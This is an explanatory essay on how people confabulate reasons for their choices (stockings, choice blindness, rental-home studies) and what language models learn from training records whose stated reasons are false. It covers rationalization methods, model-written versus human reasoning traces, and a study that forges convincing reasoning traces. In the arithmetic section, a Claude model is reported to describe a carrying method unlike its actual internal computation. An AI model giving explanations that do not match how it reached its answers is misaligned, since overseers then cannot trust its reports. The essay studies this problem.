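*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) argues that the stocking experiment asked people about the wrong cause. People may have compared the stockings in order from left to right. If a shopper switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the previous one, she will usually choose the rightmost pair, but only because she looked at it last. She would then be correct to say that its position on the table didn't matter to her. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar explanation, that shoppers are used to holding off on the first things they see.

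This is a good explanation of why people denied the effect of position. It doesn't explain why a shopper said she preferred the weave, since the weave was the same on all four pairs. Newell and Shanks are also more sceptical about unconscious influences than some of their colleagues, and Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that they understate the evidence. People also don't always favour the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites several studies in which people choosing among similar things, including pens and chairs, preferred the middle. People therefore have no consistent rule to learn from experience, so it is not surprising that shoppers had no theory about position.

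Ericsson and Simon's theory suggests a different objection. People who are asked why they chose something may never have paid attention to the cause. If so, they have to infer an answer, and some will get it wrong. But a wrong answer is little evidence about whether the same shopper could have voiced her thoughts accurately while she was comparing the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson concede much of this. They say their studies don't rule out accurate reports, for instance from people who are interrupted in the middle of a judgment or coached to pay attention to their thinking.

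*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, goes further and argues that the stocking case isn't evidence against introspection at all. It claims that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process, and that people could introspect only the process. A shopper could be well aware of comparing two pairs and choosing one without knowing what influenced the comparison. The article also claims that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it afterwards.

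The distinction is sensible, but it works as a defense of introspection because it lowers the standard. Someone who collects people's explanations of their preferences usually wants to know the causes, and the article gives no reason to think people can report them.

### Defending a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment also can't identify which people's choices depended on position, because some would presumably have taken the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to avoid this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*.

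The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter had hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. The experimenter then laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve. The participant picked up a photograph of the woman they had just rejected and immediately had to explain the choice.

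Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped three of them. Some people had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others took as long as they liked. Out of 354 swaps, people noticed 46 at the time, or 13%. Including swaps that people picked out in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. People noticed swaps more often when they had unlimited time, but not when the two women looked less alike. Of those who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

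Some of their explanations must have been false. One person chose a photo of a blonde woman, received one of a dark-haired woman, and said they had chosen her for her dark hair. Others kept to their original reason even though it no longer fitted, and said, for example, that a solemn woman had been smiling. Some reasons, such as a nice face, could have applied to either woman. Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. The only clear difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though still in only 5% of explanations.

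The similarity between ordinary and confabulated explanations doesn't show that ordinary ones are usually confabulated too, a possibility Johansson and colleagues raise. A person holding the photograph she chose may remember exactly why she chose it. If she is holding the other one, she may see something attractive in it and give that as her reason. She would sound equally sure both times, but only the second explanation would be made up. The explanations were also very short, averaging 33 characters without a swap and 38 with one, which leaves little room for differences to show.

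The same researchers have found this effect, which they call choice blindness, in several other settings. In earlier versions on a computer, people detected 19% of swaps between abstract patterns and 37% of swaps between men's faces. Eye-tracking in the experiment with men's faces confirmed that people had looked at the pictures before and after choosing. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents before the shoppers sampled their supposed choice again and explained it. The two samples differed in the way real products do, but the choice had few consequences.

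Part of the explanation may be that people rely on what their hands did. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite mistake, in which people very confidently rejected the face they wanted because they had reached it by a wrong movement. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom also found, in a later memory test, that people often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had picked, which would let them defend the wrong face sincerely.

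*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this research as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's. It shows that particular, ordinary people sincerely give reasons that can't be theirs, which the earlier experiments could only suggest. But the trick is a limited guide to everyday explanations. The 2005 team had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them, and people seldom have reason to check that the thing in their hand is the one they just pointed at.

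### Checking a person's account against 100 choices

A fairer test would find out how each person chose and compare that with how they say they chose. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that did this, with a final sample of 1,144 people.

In the first two studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In the third study, people chose between real films described by qualities such as plot and dialogue. At the end, they had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

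The researchers then fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. In the standard model, the value of a home is

V = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is how the home scores on attribute i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is how much the person cares about that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.715. Home B scores 0.5 and 1.0, which makes 0.575, and she should choose A.

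People often use shortcuts instead. They may look at a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Someone who weighted size and kitchen equally would choose home B (1.5 against 1.1). Because different weights and methods can lead to different choices, the researchers could use 100 choices to find which weights and which of six possible methods best fit what a person did, without relying on what she says. They checked that this procedure gave the right answers for simulated choosers whose methods were known. Only 40% of people used the standard method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they probably marked some accurate reports as wrong.

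After the last choice, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read a description of each shortcut and said how well it fitted what they had done.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
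| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row leaves out people who used only one attribute, about half of those in the home studies, because they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding them makes little difference. People knew much less about how they combined attributes than about which ones they cared about. They did better than the 17% expected from guessing, but more than half got some part of their method wrong, even with the shortcuts explained to them.

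The last two studies applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. New participants, acting as observers, each saw all the choices one earlier person had made and tried to work out the weights and method behind them. The observers earned a bonus for accuracy and the original choosers did not, but the choosers' average correlation was still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers averaged roughly 0.63 and 0.32. This test was harder for the choosers to pass than Nisbett and Bellows's, whose observers had only a sentence or so to go on.

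The choosers may have had an advantage over observers because they already knew their own preferences. Someone who knows she hates small homes can say that size mattered without having noticed how she chose. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain everything, because people with more experience of renting homes or watching films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. But they don't claim to have ruled it out. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson proposed also asking people for their weights before they see the options. If those earlier answers predicted the choices just as well, there would be little reason to credit introspection. People in the new studies gave their weights only after choosing.

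Decision scientists seem to have underestimated how well people know what matters to them. Before seeing the results, 147 of them predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the home studies, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. They were more accurate about whether people know how they decide. Their average guess for how many people would report their method correctly was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

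Neither result contradicts the stocking experiment. Participants saw every attribute in a table, all nine were sensible reasons for choosing a home, and they were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers also shuffled which home came first, but didn't ask whether the order had mattered. People viewing real homes don't have a table of scores, and may be less aware of what sways them.

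Accuracy also ranged across people from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Tests of attention and reasoning didn't predict who would be accurate, and neither did questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had. An employer therefore couldn't find people who explain their choices reliably by asking applicants how well they knew themselves.

### When people get it right

Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate when they noticed the real influence and still remembered it, when it was a plausible cause, and when few other plausible causes could mislead them. If a stranger hits someone and walks off, the victim can correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. The homes experiment met the first two conditions but hardly met the third, because its table listed nine attributes. People's reports were therefore more accurate than this account would suggest.

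Training in explicit rules helps too. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could describe with at least some accuracy how much weight they gave to different pieces of evidence. They attributed this to professional education, since a psychologist who has learned that a high score on a certain scale indicates severe illness can repeat the rule without observing herself apply it. Her explanation can be true even if it comes from a textbook rather than introspection, but she may still give the rule as her reason when she has departed from it.

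People are most likely to miss influences that seem too trivial or odd to count as reasons. Nisbett and Wilson list the order in which things appear, contrast with what came just before, tone of voice, and things that didn't happen, such as a colleague failing to smile. They also expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time. By these standards, a person comparing two chatbot replies should be fairly reliable when she says she rejected one for a factual error she spotted, but she is unlikely to report that she preferred the other because it appeared second. A developer can detect that effect more easily by showing other people the same replies in reverse order.

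### Causes and contents

Nearly all of this evidence is about causes. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about the contents of their own minds, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they intend to do. They thought people mistake this knowledge for awareness of the mental processes behind it. When an acquaintance of theirs was asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, he said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

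The Game of 24 solver who wrongly said she had been looking for a 6 confabulated the cause of her choice. She could make the same mistake after thinking aloud, even if every thought in her transcript really occurred.

A person can also be wrong about what she thought, by reporting a subtraction she never did, as Russo and colleagues suspected of some retrospective reports. Researchers can test a claim about a cause by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the choice changes. A claim about a passing thought is much harder to check, because the thought may have left no trace except the report.

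## What does a model learn from a record that gives the wrong reasons?

A developer who collects people's explanations of their choices will collect some false ones, usually without knowing which. Supervised fine-tuning treats false explanations the same as true ones, but some false explanations affect a model differently from others.

Suppose each training example contains a situation x, a stated reason r and a choice y, in that order. The loss depends on the joint probability of r and y given x, which *Generative Reward Models* (2024) also uses to describe training on questions, reasons and answers. It splits into two parts:

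L = − log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

The first part of the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting what people say in that situation, and the second falls as it gets better at predicting what they choose, given what they said. Neither part measures what caused the choice. With unlimited data, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so a perfect imitator would give each reason and make each choice as often as people do.

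### The stockings as training data

The stocking experiment can illustrate this, though most of the numbers below are made up. Suppose shoppers chose the four identical pairs, from left to right, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found. Suppose also that half the shoppers said they liked the knit, 30% the weave and 20% the sheerness, and that shoppers favoured the right equally whichever reason they gave.

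A perfect imitator would write "the knit" as its reason half the time, and it would choose the right-most pair 40% of the time whichever reason it had written. It would have copied both the preference for the right and the habit of citing the knit. Two other models both have a higher loss, though they might seem more sensible.

| Model | Reasons it writes | Pairs it chooses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
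| Perfect imitator | The shoppers' reasons | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 2.31 |
| Acts on its stated reasons | The shoppers' reasons | 25% each | 2.42 |
| Names position half the time | Position, otherwise the shoppers' reasons | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 3.00 |

All the pairs have the same knit, so the second model has no basis for ranking them and predicts the shoppers' choices less well. The third must assign less probability to the reasons that shoppers really gave. The mismatch between reason and choice doesn't raise the imitator's loss, but correcting it in either direction would.

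A developer could shuffle the pairs before training, so that position no longer predicted the choice. That would remove the preference for the right, but the model would still learn to talk about the knit.

### When the answer depends on the steps

Long multiplication is very different. To work out 347 × 86, a person might write 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, then add them to get 29,842. Suppose a small model that jumps straight to the answer gives the correct number a probability of 0.001, which adds about 6.9 to the loss. With the two products already written, it only has to add them, and the probability might rise to 0.99, which adds 0.01. On any example, the benefit of having the reason is

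log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)

This is about 6.9 for the multiplication and zero for the stockings, so training strongly pushes the model to use the products but does not push it to use the remark about the knit.

The final answer also provides a check on the steps. Someone who wrote 2,072 by mistake would normally end up with 29,832, so a developer who discarded wrong answers would discard the faulty steps too. A shopper's choice provides no such check on what she says about sheerness. How much protection the final answer gives depends on the model as well as the problem, because a model that can multiply the numbers without writing anything down relies less on the steps.

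Many records fall between these extremes, and some of them look better than they are. Suppose an admissions officer favours applicants from one group. He writes that grades matter most when the favoured applicant has better grades, and that test scores matter most when that applicant has better test scores. Each file makes sense by itself. A model that imitated him perfectly would learn to choose its criterion according to the applicant's group and then apply it correctly. If someone changed "grades" to "test scores" in the model's written reasoning, its decision might change too, so the stated reason would be a real step in its computation. But the text would still leave out the most important step, which is how the model chose the criterion.

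### Why people can explain wrong labels

In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) cites research by Norton and colleagues in which people used legitimate information to justify admission decisions that they had based on illegitimate factors such as race. Tan mainly discusses the explanations that researchers often pay people to write when labeling text. Researchers use these explanations to train models or to judge the explanations that models write. Tan argues that researchers shouldn't assume that people's explanations are valid.

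One reason is that explaining takes more understanding than predicting. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. People who know they shouldn't slap a stranger may also struggle to say why. People can give a correct label by recognising what the right answer looks like, and then have to come up with an explanation that they didn't need for choosing the label.

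In one dataset, for example, people explained why one sentence did or didn't follow from another. In one pair, the first sentence said that several bikers were on a stone road with spectators watching, and the second said that the bikers were on a stone road. The second obviously follows from the first, but the annotator gave an irrelevant reason, that the spectators implied a bike competition. A model trained on this example is given the right answer with a useless reason.

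People can also give reasons for labels that are wrong, and the way researchers ask for explanations probably makes this easier. A film review may contain both praise and complaints, but Tan notes that researchers often ask annotators to mark only the words that support the label. Someone who has mistakenly labelled a negative review as positive can usually find some praise to mark.

A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. Suppose 90% of labels are right, and annotators can write a convincing explanation for 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that a label is right from 90% to only about 91%. A developer who used explanations to filter out wrong labels would remove only 20% of them.

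Tan concludes that researchers should be sceptical about using human explanations as extra supervision, or as an answer key for explanations written by models. The paper argues from examples, so it doesn't show how often explanations go wrong. Tan also allows that some explanations can be useful. Some are instructions, such as checking whether the words "and his wife" appear between two people's names to find out if they are married. A researcher can test how well that rule works on new sentences, whatever the annotator was thinking when she wrote it.

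### Writing the reason after the answer

Several methods deliberately produce a reason for an existing answer. In the notation above, they draw r from p(r | x, y) instead of p(r | x).

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, built a system that gives reasons for the moves of a program playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog dodges cars and jumps between floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud while playing and then matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs of moves and reasons. The researchers wrote a grammar that generated many more sentences of the same kind. They then trained a neural network to turn a position and a move into a reason.

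On three different maps, the network gave the type of reason specified by the grammar 69% to 80% of the time. Always giving the most common type would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. This shows that the reasons suited the situation, but not that they were the program's reasons, and Ehsan and colleagues say they need not be. When 53 adults watched three robots make identical moves, they still preferred the one that gave humanlike reasons to one that announced its moves and one that displayed numbers.

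In a larger version, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players. They describe the method as thinking aloud, but the game paused after each move for the player to explain it, so the explanations are retrospective reports given in response to a request for reasons. In a test with 128 people, the network's explanations got better ratings than randomly chosen player explanations, but worse ratings than the best player explanations.

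The researchers also compared two versions of the network. One received only a small area around the frog, which is all a program needs to play well, and the other received the whole board. Of the people who compared their explanations, 48 said the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the player's ability and 15 said the other did. But the whole-board network can mention a distant log that a program receiving only the small area had no information about. People may therefore have had more confidence in the explanations that were less likely to be true of such a program.

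Invented reasons can also become training data for the model that makes the choices. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the language model GPT-J to write reasons and answers, and kept those with correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer and asked for a reason again, a step they call rationalization. They removed the correct answer from the prompt and trained the model as if it had produced the reason without help. They repeated the process with the newly trained model until it stopped improving.

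| What the model trained on | Everyday-knowledge questions (CommonsenseQA) | School maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Reasons it wrote without seeing the answer | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| The same, plus reasons it wrote after seeing the answer | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Rationalization helped noticeably on the everyday questions and hardly at all on the maths problems. It also helped the model learn to add faster. After one round with rationalization, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32%. Some of the benefit may have come from training on more questions rather than from the reasons, because rationalization raised the share of everyday questions the model could train on from 70% to 87%.

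Keeping only correct answers filtered out bad reasoning much better for addition than for the everyday questions. A wrong step in a sum almost always led to a wrong answer, though less reliably when the model had already seen the right answer. The everyday questions had five options, so a model could guess correctly a fifth of the time even with bad reasoning. Some of the reasons that were kept only asserted that the answer had to have a certain property and that the chosen option had it.

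Zelikman and colleagues also tried making the model's attempts more random to collect more correct answers. This produced more correct answers with bad reasoning behind them. Training on those made the model worse, and its written steps eventually became meaningless. This is fairly direct evidence that wrong reasons harm a model when the answer depends on them.

Companies that hide their models' chains of thought have given other developers a new motive to invent reasons. In *TraceForge*, Yan Wang (2026) trained a model from the Qwen family to write a reasoning trace that leads to an answer it has already seen. Wang trained a second model to tell these traces from real Qwen traces, and trained the first to write traces that the second would classify as real. Wang then trained two copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 examples from coding sessions with Anthropic's Fable 5. Both copies were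 trained on Fable 5's answers, one with Fable 5's real traces and the other with invented ones.

The copy with invented traces did better on two sets of programming problems. It scored 68.3% against 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% against 52.4% on MBPP+. Wang trained each copy only once, and the HumanEval+ difference could easily be noise, because the copy with real traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% on that test partway through training before recovering. The MBPP+ result is more convincing because the copy with invented traces led at all five points where Wang measured it.

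Wang suspects that the invented traces worked better because their style was familiar to the smaller model. Traces invented by a different method worked far worse. With answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller model solved 3.7% and 6.6% of the problems after training on those traces, compared with 59.2% and 60.1% with Wang's method. The worse traces often restated the answer without deriving it. Wang scored the traces only on how much they looked like Qwen's own, so the experiment doesn't show how many were correct.

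### Adding one way and explaining another

A model can also describe itself wrongly even when the people it learned from described themselves correctly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum and the other works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate put the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit was 5, the answer had to be 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

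Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guidance. Training on a bare "36 + 59 = 95" rewards any method that produces 95, while training on a teacher's explanation of addition rewards a description of carrying. Although the teacher's explanation is true, unlike the talk about knit in the stockings example, nothing in the loss in either case makes the model's explanation match how it gets its answer.

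Other researchers have found that other models add by methods that don't look much like carrying the 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helix with what they call the Clock algorithm. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circular representations of numbers.

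Anthropic acknowledges that its tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, so the account of the two paths is probably incomplete. Claude also gave its explanation after answering. If it had first written out the sum with the carried 1, it could have used those digits to reach 95, and the schoolbook description might have been true.

### Can a wrong reason still help?

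Mistakes matter less when different people make different ones. Suppose 40% of people correctly name the cause of a choice, and the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong causes. Most people are wrong, but a model that always writes its most probable reason will be right every time, because the true cause has 40% and each false one has only 10%. (A model that gives each reason as often as people do will still be wrong 60% of the time.)

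Averaging doesn't help with the stockings. None of the shoppers named position, so adding records from a million more like them would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong reasons. Nisbett and Bellows's readers and observers also gave very similar explanations, which suggests that people share many of their mistakes about causes. Averaging should work better for arithmetic slips than for explanations of preferences.

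A reason can also do more for the model than it did for the person who wrote it. The STaR paper describes a model that writes a reason before its answer with the formula

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

Someone may have invented a reason after choosing an answer, but a model trained on the record has to write the reason first and can then use it to choose the answer. To find the model's overall chance of giving a particular answer, we take its chance of giving that answer after each reason it might write, and average these chances, weighted by how likely it is to write each reason.

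One of the STaR prompts includes the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out. The reason given is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, which is a grocery cart. A person would probably think of the cart immediately and add the reason afterwards. Writing the reason first may still help a weak model reject wrong choices such as "mouth" and "fruit market", but only if it can write a useful reason without already knowing the answer.

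| Recorded reason | Can the model write it before finding the answer? | Does it help find the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "I liked the knit", for identical stockings | Yes | No |
| "347 × 6 = 2,082" | Yes | Yes |
| "We need to make 6", for 4, 7, 8 and 8 | Only after some of the search | Yes |

Rationalization improved performance on the everyday questions, which suggests that many invented reasons resemble the multiplication step. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the extra questions may also have helped. Zelikman and colleagues say that when and why rationalization works needs more study.

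A false reason can also make a model worse if the model learns to use it to reach its answers. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating, and students said that this had made them like him less. But the accent was essentially the same in both versions, so they had apparently found it irritating because they disliked him. A model trained only on the responses of students who saw the cold version could learn to write "his accent is irritating" and then give a low rating because of it. It might then give a low rating to a friendly teacher with the same accent, which the students who saw the warm version did not do.

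### Predicting a choice and explaining it

The students' remark about the accent would probably help someone predict their ratings, even though it was wrong about the cause. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues that researchers who use language models to study human decisions often overlook the difference between predicting a decision and explaining it. A model may predict what people choose and write plausible reasons for it. Wang thinks it deserves credit for both, but not for explaining the decisions, because a system could do the same by predicting choices well and then adding a persuasive story.

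Wang's strongest case concerns reasons that improve a model's predictions. Researchers have trained models to write reasoning about gambles and then predict which gamble a person will take. Even if the reasoning mentions a fear of losses and the prediction is right, the person may not have feared losses. The reasoning could faithfully describe how the model made its prediction, but the person might have compared average winnings or noticed only the largest prize.

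Wang says that to claim more, researchers should state exactly what they are trying to explain and find a test that a mere narrator would fail. For the gambles, they could present the same outcomes as gains or as losses and see whether choices shift as a fear of losses predicts. A model trained on the stocking data would fail a similar test in which someone rearranged the pairs, because its explanations about knit would give no reason to expect shoppers to still favour whichever pair was now on the right.

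Wang considers several objections to this demanding standard. Some researchers value accurate prediction more than explanation, and others think a reason is good enough if it helps a user understand or challenge a decision. Wang accepts both views as long as nobody presents the predictions or reasons as evidence of what caused the decision. That seems right, though the Frogger studies suggest that users may not distinguish a helpful reason from the actual cause.

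Another objection is that people's own explanations are often wrong, so it is unfair to expect more of models. Wang replies that psychologists don't accept people's explanations without further evidence either.

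## Are human-written steps better training data than model-written ones?

If people's accounts of their own thinking are so often wrong, a developer might prefer to let models write the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek makes the best-known case for this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It argues that human traces cost too much to collect in bulk, pass people's cognitive biases on to the model, and keep it from finding better methods than people use. It adds that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, which a model may need to learn from.

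### Training on answers alone

To avoid using human-written reasoning, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, starting from a base model that had only learned to predict text. The training questions had checkable answers and included the Game of 24. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded each attempt only for a correct answer and for following the format.

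Training then compared each attempt's reward, rᵢ, with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Ignoring the format, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

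R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need to collect human traces specially for this kind of problem. But the model didn't learn to reason without people, because the base model had already been trained on a huge amount of human mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this training let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek also didn't train a comparison model on real human traces, so the experiment can't show whether they would have helped or hurt.

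The argument that human examples cap a model's performance has a further problem, which is that reinforcement learning may have a cap of its own. One way to look for it is to let a model attempt each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but at least one of 256 attempts will succeed 99.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a model much more likely to succeed on its first attempt without enabling it to solve any new problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that this is roughly what happens, and that training on a stronger model's traces does enable a model to solve new problems.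 The traces in that comparison came from DeepSeek-R1 and the student had only 7 billion parameters, so the limit on reinforcement learning may not apply to current models or training methods. But the comparison suggests that copying someone else's steps can teach a model methods it wouldn't have found alone.

Training on answers also requires answers that a program can check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs for this reason, and it used human-written examples for tasks without a reliable check, such as writing. But people's reasons are least reliable when the answer is a matter of taste.

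### Why DeepSeek put a human style back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train its successor, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of traces in a conversational, human-like style. R1-Zero had generated the reasoning in these traces. Annotators then reworded some of them to sound more natural, a language model reworded more the same way, and people checked the results.

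DeepSeek's motive was mainly commercial. Users find a response more engaging when the model reasons in the first person, although DeepSeek concedes that this may also lead them to trust it more than they should. The rewording made the traces more legible, but not necessarily more faithful. (DeepSeek later also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language.)

After this first stage, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME. The base model had scored 15.6%, so the reworded traces seem to have helped a great deal. The score was still well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, but this model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the gap isn't evidence that the human style did damage. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the gap to the small number of examples, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. People supplied only the wording of the traces, so the comparison can't show whether human reasoning makes good training data.

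### Polished solutions and model-written ones

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that DeepSeek didn't. They fine-tuned small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on three kinds of trace. People wrote the first kind, which was correct and carefully checked. A larger model wrote the other two, one with right final answers and one with wrong final answers. Developers normally throw away traces with wrong answers.

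On MATH, a set of competition problems, models with 2 and 8 billion parameters scored 17% and 19% after training on the human solutions, and up to 23% after training on model-written traces. In the same paper, the two models had already scored 17% and 19% before any fine-tuning, when the prompt contained four worked examples, which makes the human solutions look even less useful.

The table includes two other tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short programming problems). "Paraphrased" means that the larger model reworded the human solutions.

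| Test and model | Human | Human, paraphrased | Model-written, right answers | Model-written, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 17% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH, Gemma 9B | 30% | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 29% | – | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 39% | – | 58% | 59% |
| MBPP, Gemma 2B | 22% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP, Llama 8B | 40% | 45% | 49% | 43% |
| MBPP, Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 46% | 47% | 45% |

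Even models trained on traces with wrong answers scored higher than models trained on human solutions in every row. The advantage is large on GSM8K. On MATH it is two percentage points, or ten of the 500 test problems, and each figure is a model's best score at any point in training, so I wouldn't be confident in the MATH result alone.

One of the two explanations Chandra and colleagues offer is that model-written text is closer to what the student model would write anyway, so the student has less to learn about style. At the start of training, the smaller Gemma model's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions, but 0.57 and 0.58 on the two kinds of model-written trace. The paraphrase test supports this explanation. The larger model reworded the human solutions under instructions to keep them correct and add no new details, and every student still learned better from the reworded solutions than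 from the originals.

However, the rewording barely changed the measure of closeness. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. Such a small shift seems unlikely to explain a rise from 30% to 37%, a larger gain than the 9-billion-parameter model made from wholly model-written traces. The larger model may have made some steps easier to follow despite its instructions. Chandra and colleagues accept that their measures of closeness are indirect.

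Other evidence also suggests that models learn better from traces similar to their own. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model learned better from its own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a more capable model. A stronger model may use different notation or skip steps that the student needs, so the student has to learn a new style and harder mathematics at the same time. Wang suspected something similar when a model learned better from invented traces in a familiar style than from real ones.

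The second explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer can still contain many good steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten such traces from the larger Gemma model and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses from six, where the choice had to include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It described overlapping cases, counted three ways for each, and reached the correct total of 9 by luck.

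Model-written traces lose their advantage over human solutions when too many flawed traces are mixed in. The researchers mixed traces full of invented formulas and false claims into the good model-written ones. With a quarter of the traces flawed, the smaller Gemma model scored 18% on MATH, slightly above the 17% from human solutions. Its score fell to 14% with half the traces flawed and 8% with all of them flawed. The starting loss hardly changed, so closeness can't make up for reasoning that is wrong throughout.

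Correctness mattered most on Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a target number that varies. Three student models scored 34% to 38% after training on traces with right answers, and 16% to 21% after training on traces with wrong answers. The dataset has no human solutions, so it can't show how training on human-written steps would have compared.

The human traces in this study were finished solutions, and nobody had recorded the solvers' thinking as they worked, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of recording. A think-aloud transcript would contain false starts that a finished solution lacks, but its fragmented sentences might be even further from a model's usual style.

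### Asking experts to write down their thinking

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues came closer to testing recorded thought in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025). They asked former competitive mathematicians to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail, without imitating the style of reasoning models. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these written solutions and tested it on 256 competition problems.

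After training on the experts' writing, the model got 5.5% of the problems right on a single attempt. It got 19.3% after training on 50 traces of similar length from QwQ, a reasoning model. The untrained model got 5.4% with 20 of QwQ's traces in its prompt, so training on the experts' writing seems to have added almost nothing.

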